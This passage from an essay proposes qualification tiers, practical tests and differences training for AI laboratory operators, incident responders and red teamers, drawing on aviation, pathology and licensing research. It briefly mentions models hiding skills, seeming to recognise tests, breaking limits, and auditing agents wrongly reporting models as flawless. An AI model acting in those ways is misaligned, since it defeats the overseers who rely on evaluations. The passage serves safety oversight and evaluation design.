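| An airport X-ray officer | – | – | A score every month | – | False threats in images of real bags |

The schemes differ most in the last column. Only reactor operators, smear readers and airport officers are regularly tested on cases whose answers the examiner already knows.

Much of the variation depends on how visible errors are and how fast the system changes. A commander's mistakes at a fire show within hours, so agencies can judge commanders by watching them work. Fire also behaves much as it did a generation ago, so a qualification can last for years. A smear reader's mistakes can stay hidden for years. But cancer cells don't change their appearance, so a laboratory can keep using a slide once pathologists have agreed on what it shows.

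Penetration testers are the hardest case because nobody sees the flaws they miss, and the software they attack changes so quickly that a planted flaw soon looks dated. Examiners have to keep building new test cases, which is expensive. That may be why the British and EU rules rely so heavily on titles, references and years of service.

These two features don't explain every case. Mammogram reading changes about as slowly as smear reading, and its misses are just as hard to detect, yet in the United States only smear readers have to take a test. This seems to be because a newspaper investigated smear reading and Congress reacted.

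Among AI staff, operators' errors are the easiest to check, and responders' errors are partly visible. Red teamers are in the same position as penetration testers, but the systems they test change even faster.

### Four tiers

The scheme below is a new construction, put together here from these cases. No laboratory, regulator or professional body has adopted it.

- A **supervised trainee** works beside a qualified person, who signs for the result.
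- An **independent practitioner** works alone, within a plan that somebody else has approved.
- A **team lead** writes the plan, supervises the others and signs the report.
- An **authorising officer** decides whether a dangerous test may start or restart, and whether a clean report is good enough to use in a release decision.

A tier covers one kind of work and, for red teamers, one area of risk, such as cyber or biology. Under the CDC's guidelines for pathogen laboratories, experienced staff return to entry level when they move up a biosafety level. A cyber specialist who moves to biology tests would likewise start again. A tier doesn't replace authorisation for a particular model or checks on trustworthiness. Contractors' staff need to qualify for the same tiers as employees, since neither of the two companies involved noticed Anthropic's open connection.

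If a number in the next three tables comes from one of the cases, the table names the case. Every other number is a judgement. None of the tables sets minimum hours of training, because the practical test matters more and some people will need very little teaching to pass it.

#### Operators

| Tier | Permitted tasks | Training | Practical test | Supervised assignments | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
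| Trainee | Prepare tests beside a practitioner | Isolation, passwords, how to stop a run | Stop a harmless run and save its logs | None | Reach the next tier within 12 months, the limit for US military cyber responders |
| Practitioner | Seal and run closed test networks | A course built from the job, on a copy of the real network | Find all 14 open routes in three practice networks (14 is from the X-ray arithmetic) | Five complete setups, the number of manipulations for reactor trainees | One setup a month and a test every year, as for reactor operators |
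| Team lead | Run tests with internet access; sign for contractors' networks | Setting limits for a model, live monitoring, dividing checks between companies | Stop a simulated agent within five minutes each time it breaks its limits | Five tests with internet access | The same test every six months |
| Authorising officer | Approve the first test of a new model, and restarts | Past incidents, resisting pressure to start | Judge eight plans, refusing all four unsafe ones and approving at least three of the others | Sit in on five decisions | The same test every year, with new plans |

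#### Incident responders

| Tier | Permitted tasks | Training | Practical test | Supervised assignments | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | Watch alerts beside a practitioner; pause any run but clear no alert | Logs, the shutdown procedure, past incidents | Stop every copy of a harmless model from a checklist | None | Reach the next tier within 12 months, as above |
| Practitioner | Pause runs and clear alerts alone | Ordinary cyber response, and how to check a model's account of itself | Pause four dangerous runs within 30 minutes, OpenAI's limit, and clear three of four false alarms | 20 real alerts | Seven 8-hour shifts a quarter, the reactor minimum, and a drill like the test every quarter |
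| Team lead | Direct the response and warn victims | Evidence, cooperation between agents, legal deadlines | All six tasks in the sample task book for AI incident leads | Two full exercises and one real incident | A full exercise every six months |
| Authorising officer | Approve restarts after serious incidents; decide what outsiders must know | How agents find new routes, reporting law | Judge eight restart requests, four of them unsafe, with the same pass mark as for operators' plans | Sit in on five decisions | The same test every year, with new requests |

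#### Red teamers

| Tier | Permitted tasks | Training | Practical test | Supervised assignments | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | Put prepared questions to public models; probe unreleased ones beside a practitioner | Elicitation and one field of danger | Reproduce five known attacks from notes | None | Reach the next tier within 12 months, as above |
| Practitioner | Test unreleased models and report dangers; contribute to a clean report without signing it | Auditing agents, other tools, choosing which transcripts to read | Among 24 models, find ten of 12 flaws and flag no more than two clean models | Three full evaluations | Two planted models a quarter, and a full test every year, as for smear readers |
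| Team lead | Design tests and sign clean reports | Statistics of testing, working with scientists from other fields | Find the serious fault in at least five of six old test plans | Five evaluations in all, the number EU banks ask of an outside team | The practitioner's requirements and one new set of plans a year |
| Authorising officer | Accept or refuse clean reports for a release decision; grant exceptions | What a clean report can and can't establish | Judge eight reports, four of them inadequate, with the same pass mark as for operators' plans | Sit in on five decisions | The same test every year, with new reports |

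Even a trainee may pause a run or report a danger, because others can restart a harmless run and check the report. Only higher-tier staff may clear an alert or sign a report that finds no danger, because a mistake there may go unnoticed.

An authorising officer should already have qualified as a practitioner in the same kind of work. Otherwise the laboratory would copy a weakness of CHECK, where the person who vets applications may be less qualified than the applicants. The officer also shouldn't report to whoever wants to launch the model. In a small laboratory one person may have to fill roles at several tiers, but nobody should approve their own work.

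### What counts as good enough

The minimum standard for operators can be close to perfect, because every planted route has a definite answer and good software can do much of the searching. Someone who finds 99% of open routes will find all 14 planted routes about 87% of the time, compared with only 4% for someone who finds 80%. Repeat checks on a sample of real networks show how the operator performs outside the examination.

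Four drills a year give each responder 16 real alarms in total. If a responder pauses all 16 runs, the laboratory can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 83% of similar alarms, provided their skill stays about the same through the year. Real incidents are also evidence, but after a mistake the laboratory should run a new drill before it takes away anyone's tier, because staff who expect to lose their position for admitting an error will probably admit fewer.

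Red teamers' errors are the hardest to count, so their minimum standard has to combine three kinds of evidence. One is planted flaws, which give a rough detection rate. A tester who finds 10 of 12 planted flaws in the examination could have a true rate as low as 56%. If she then finds 7 of 8 planted in her ordinary work over the next year, the combined lower limit rises to about 66%, assuming the two sets of flaws are equally hard to find.

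Repeated independent tests add information about natural flaws. Suppose Ines finds 12 flaws in a model, and a second tester, who hasn't seen her notes, finds ten. Eight are the same. Ines therefore found eight of the second tester's ten, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. If *a* and *b* are the numbers that the two testers find and *m* is the number they both find, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

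Here *N* is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together they found 14 different flaws, so about one is still unfound. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is too optimistic when both testers overlook the same kind of flaw. If the model has another five flaws that neither looked for, the true total is 20 and Ines found only 60%. The second tester should therefore have a different background and, if possible, different tools. The formula also gives no estimate when both testers find nothing, so a laboratory cannot use it to check a clean result.

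Reviewing the method can still help in that case. The reviewer checks whether the testers had a version of the model that doesn't refuse, how many fresh attempts they made, what the model could do with better tools, and which dangers they left out. A laboratory can reject a clean report because the method was poor, even if nobody learns whether the testers missed anything.

A red teamer would have to reach the pass mark on planted flaws, have some of her real work retested, and use a method that a qualified reviewer accepts. A good result on one requirement shouldn't excuse a failure on another. Even together, the three checks provide little information about dangers that nobody at the laboratory has thought of.

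### Differences training for new models

A laboratory may change its models several times a year and can't put everyone through a full course each time. Airlines have a similar problem when they buy a new variant of an aircraft their pilots already fly. They use "differences training", which covers only what has changed.

The American rule, set out in eCFR's *Differences training and related aircraft differences training*, applies when the regulator finds that differences between aircraft of the same type make additional training necessary. Crew must then study every subject and practise every manoeuvre from the initial training for the aircraft, except those the regulator finds unnecessary.

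The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades differences from A to E, and its *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) sets out what each level requires. The AI half of this table is a judgement.

| Level | Training and check for pilots | Trigger at an AI laboratory | What AI staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Self-study, with no immediate check | A new version with the same tools and almost the same test results | Read a notice |
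| B | A lecture or computer lesson, then a check on the task or system | A new command for stopping a run | Take a lesson and demonstrate the command |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces the system, then a check on it | A new monitoring console | Practise on the console and handle three test alerts |
| D | Exercises in a realistic, real-time simulation, then a check on the differences | The model gains long-term memory or can work with other agents | Test eight models, four of them with flaws that involve the new ability |
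| E | Training in a full flight simulator, then normally a full check | The model may have a new kind of dangerous capability, or seems to recognise tests | Repeat the full course and test |

A Level E difference can lead to a separate type rating, the endorsement a pilot needs for a particular type of large aircraft. The FAA doesn't let airlines use a lower-level method in place of a required one, so a lecture can't replace a simulator. The FAA can also set different levels for training and checking.

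Two more FAA rules would suit AI laboratories. A pilot must be current on the original aircraft before taking a check that covers only the differences, and passing that check doesn't postpone the regular one. Under the second rule, a red teamer who had completed several short updates would still take the full test every year.

Small changes can also add up. Five versions in a row might each need only Level A training, even though the fifth differs greatly from the first. The laboratory should therefore compare each new model with the one used in the tester's last full test. It should also reassess the level after any incident staff can't explain, or when it gives testers a much better auditing agent.

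#### Who sets the level

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer has a reason to keep the required training level low. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that one of the programme's main goals was for pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than Level B training to fly the MAX. The new aircraft had flight control software, MCAS, that could move the horizontal part of the tail without a command from the pilots. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

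In 2016 Boeing obtained the FAA's approval to remove references to the MCAS software from the flight crew manual and training materials. The Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted by the committee, said the software was later cited as a contributing or possibly contributing factor in two fatal crashes. The committee couldn't tell whether Boeing had intended to deceive anyone, but it concluded that the company had kept important information from pilots.

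A team that wants to release an AI model on time has a similar reason to call it a minor update. The authorising officer should therefore set the level, and the team should have to show that the parts it wants to skip haven't changed.

The laboratory also needs to try its course on ordinary staff, because a red-teaming course that works for the people who built the model may not work for a tester who has never seen the model. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that, since the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA's evaluations of pilot training for new transport aircraft must include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, from American and foreign carriers.

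Aviation has a large advantage over AI because a manufacturer has drawings of every part it changed. An AI developer knows what training it gave the model but may not know how the model's behaviour changed, so any list of differences will be incomplete. This is a good reason to keep the full course as the default and to choose the higher level when the evidence is unclear.

### Ines goes through the tiers

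Suppose Ines's laboratory already has the scheme when it hires her. Her penetration testing certificate shows she can attack a server, so she skips the lessons on that, but she still starts as a trainee for cyberattack tests. Over four months she works on three evaluations beside a practitioner. During one, she finds that a model can steal passwords. A colleague reproduces the attack, and the finding counts in full although she is only a trainee.

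In her fifth month she takes the 24-model test. She finds nine flaws and flags one clean model, so she fails by one flaw. The three flaws she missed all involve hidden skills, which means she needs practice in elicitation. Two months later, on new models, she finds 11 flaws and flags one clean model. The laboratory records both results, which together come to 20 flaws out of 24, or 83%. This may understate her present skill because she practised between the tests.

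Ines is now a practitioner and can test unreleased models alone. When a new model arrives that can pass messages to other agents, the authorising officer sets the differences at Level D. Ines practises reading logs from several agents at once and takes the eight-model check. Her yearly test stays on its original date.

In her second year Ines manages a budget and stops testing, so her qualification lapses. Airlines give requalification training to crew who have missed required training or checks (eCFR). Ines requalifies in a similar way, by working beside a colleague, catching up on the changes she missed and repeating the full test.

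After two more evaluations she has the five she needs to apply for team lead. The examiners give her six old test plans, each with one serious fault. In one, the testers took a refusal as proof that the model lacked the skill. In another, they counted 100 similar prompts as 100 separate trials. She finds five of the six and may now sign clean reports on models' cyberattack skills. When she joins a biology test the following month, she is a trainee again and a microbiologist leads the team.

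Some years later the laboratory asks her to become an authorising officer. She leaves the testing team, sits in on five decisions and judges eight reports, four of which she should refuse. Her manager reminds her that the launch is on Friday. She fails if she approves an inadequate report, however many flaws she found as a tester.

### What licensing did in other occupations

Employers set tiers, which are much less restrictive than licences, but both keep people out of work they might do well. Economists have measured how licensing affects wages, supply and quality, and the results give little reason to assume that stricter entry rules help.

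Some U.S. states license occupations that others do not. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses these differences to estimate the effect of moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed. Wages rise by 15% and employment falls by 29%. Customers value the licensed work more, but this offsets only 80% of the price increase. Overall, licensing reduces the value that workers and customers get from the occupation by about 12%.

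Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, also estimate that licensing reduces labour supply by an average of 17% to 27%. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a large website where people hire professionals for home improvements. Stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with greater customer satisfaction.

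The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from midwifery. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied the years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 American states and at least a dozen cities and towns began to license midwives. Licensing reduced deaths among mothers by 7% to 8%. With roughly 700 deaths per 100,000 births at the time, that would mean about 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births. To check whether better hygiene in general explained the drop, they also looked at deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth, and the results suggested that it did not.

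The laws behind this result varied widely, so the overall estimate doesn't show which requirement saved lives. California required midwives to graduate from a recognised school and pass an examination, while Mississippi judged their character, cleanliness and intelligence.

Midwives are in some ways the best comparison for AI testers. They were previously unregulated, a bad mistake could kill, and the researchers could count the deaths. Kleiner and Soltas, by contrast, had to infer quality from what customers were willing to pay. That works reasonably well when customers can judge quality, but the buyer of a red-team report can't see what the testers missed and may even prefer a report that finds nothing. Kleiner and Soltas also assume that mistakes don't harm outsiders, though they accept that such harm could justify a licence. In AI testing, outsiders would suffer most of the harm. Their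 estimate of a 12% loss therefore can't be applied to AI staff.

The effect on the supply of testers could be more relevant. Suppose 100 testers each examine one dangerous model, and together they catch 60% of the models. If tiers cut the number of testers by 29%, the remaining 71 would have to catch about 85% to find as many, and few training courses are likely to improve people that much.

However, the laboratory can delay the release of the 29 models it knows nobody has tested, whereas it can't identify the 40 dangerous models that the original testers wrongly passed. Fewer, better testers are therefore worth having if the laboratory waits for them. If it releases the untested models on schedule, the tiers could make things worse.

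### Objections

People who are good at breaking AI models often have unusual backgrounds, and a formal scheme could keep them out. Evidence from accounting supports this concern. According to the Institute for Justice's *Why Licensing Fails*, requiring an extra year of education reduced first-time examination candidates by 15% with no difference in quality. The rule deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones, possibly because strong candidates give up more work to spend a year in school. However, the institute argues against licensing, and quality is hard to measure in accounting too. One study of the rule, listed in the institute's *Appendix C*, judged accountants by their time to promotion and how long they stayed at a firm.

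The tiers avoid most of this drawback because they require no degree or fixed period of study. A gifted newcomer could take the 24-model test right after the three supervised evaluations. A specialist who fails it because they are brilliant at one kind of attack but poor at the rest could still work under a team lead, and anyone's finding counts once a colleague has reproduced it. The specialist couldn't sign a clean report, which is a sensible restriction for someone with a narrow range. The supervised evaluations would still put off some people, particularly those with another job.

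Paperwork is a harder problem. The US Defense Department found it easier to count certificates than to assess people at work, and AI laboratories would be tempted to do the same. Requirements also tend to accumulate. R Street Institute (2026) reports that states very rarely stop licensing an occupation once they have started. In Maryland, fees for occupations licensed since 2012 or earlier had risen by 3% since the original rules, and required education time had risen by 6%. Some of these requirements are poor measures of skill. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* points out that being able to pay a fee is weaker evidence of ability than education or experience.

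A laboratory can limit the growth in requirements by giving each one an end date. After two years, it would drop any course or minimum number of assignments that wasn't associated with better scores on planted flaws. But this takes more data than most laboratories have. With 30 testers, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be distinguishable from chance, so a modest but real benefit could easily be missed. Several laboratories could pool their results if they trusted one another with the scores. Until then, laboratories will have to judge requirements on weak evidence, and the simplest safeguard is to let a good test result replace a missing certificate but never the reverse.

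The tiers will also go out of date. Differences training covers new models, but examiners also have to update the test, because one built on last year's flaws could pass people who would miss this year's. For a practitioner, the yearly test takes eight working days and the planted models about two more, together about 4.5% of a 220-day working year. Building and testing the flawed models would take much more of other people's time, so a small laboratory might do better to share an examination with others. If nobody has time to renew the test, the laboratory should let the qualifications expire and have two people repeat the important work, because an old certificate could give it false confidence.

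Finally, AI agents may soon do most of the testing. This objection could well be right for the practitioner tier. An agent doesn't get tired and can take a far longer examination than a person. If it finds 83% of 300 planted flaws, the margin of error is only about four percentage points, whereas Ines's result on 12 flaws leaves her true rate very uncertain. A laboratory should give agents the same kind of test as people, and let the agents take over the search wherever they reliably do better on flaws they haven't seen before.

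The team lead and authorising officer would still be needed, since Anthropic's agents missed a real incident and, in the sabotage game, two saboteurs that a person then caught. An agent built from the same model it is testing may also share that model's blind spots. As agents improve, the examinations for people should spend less time on finding flaws by hand and more on noticing when an agent has wrongly reported that a model has no flaws. The examiner can plant that kind of error too, by giving candidates an agent's report on a model with a flaw that the agent is known to miss.
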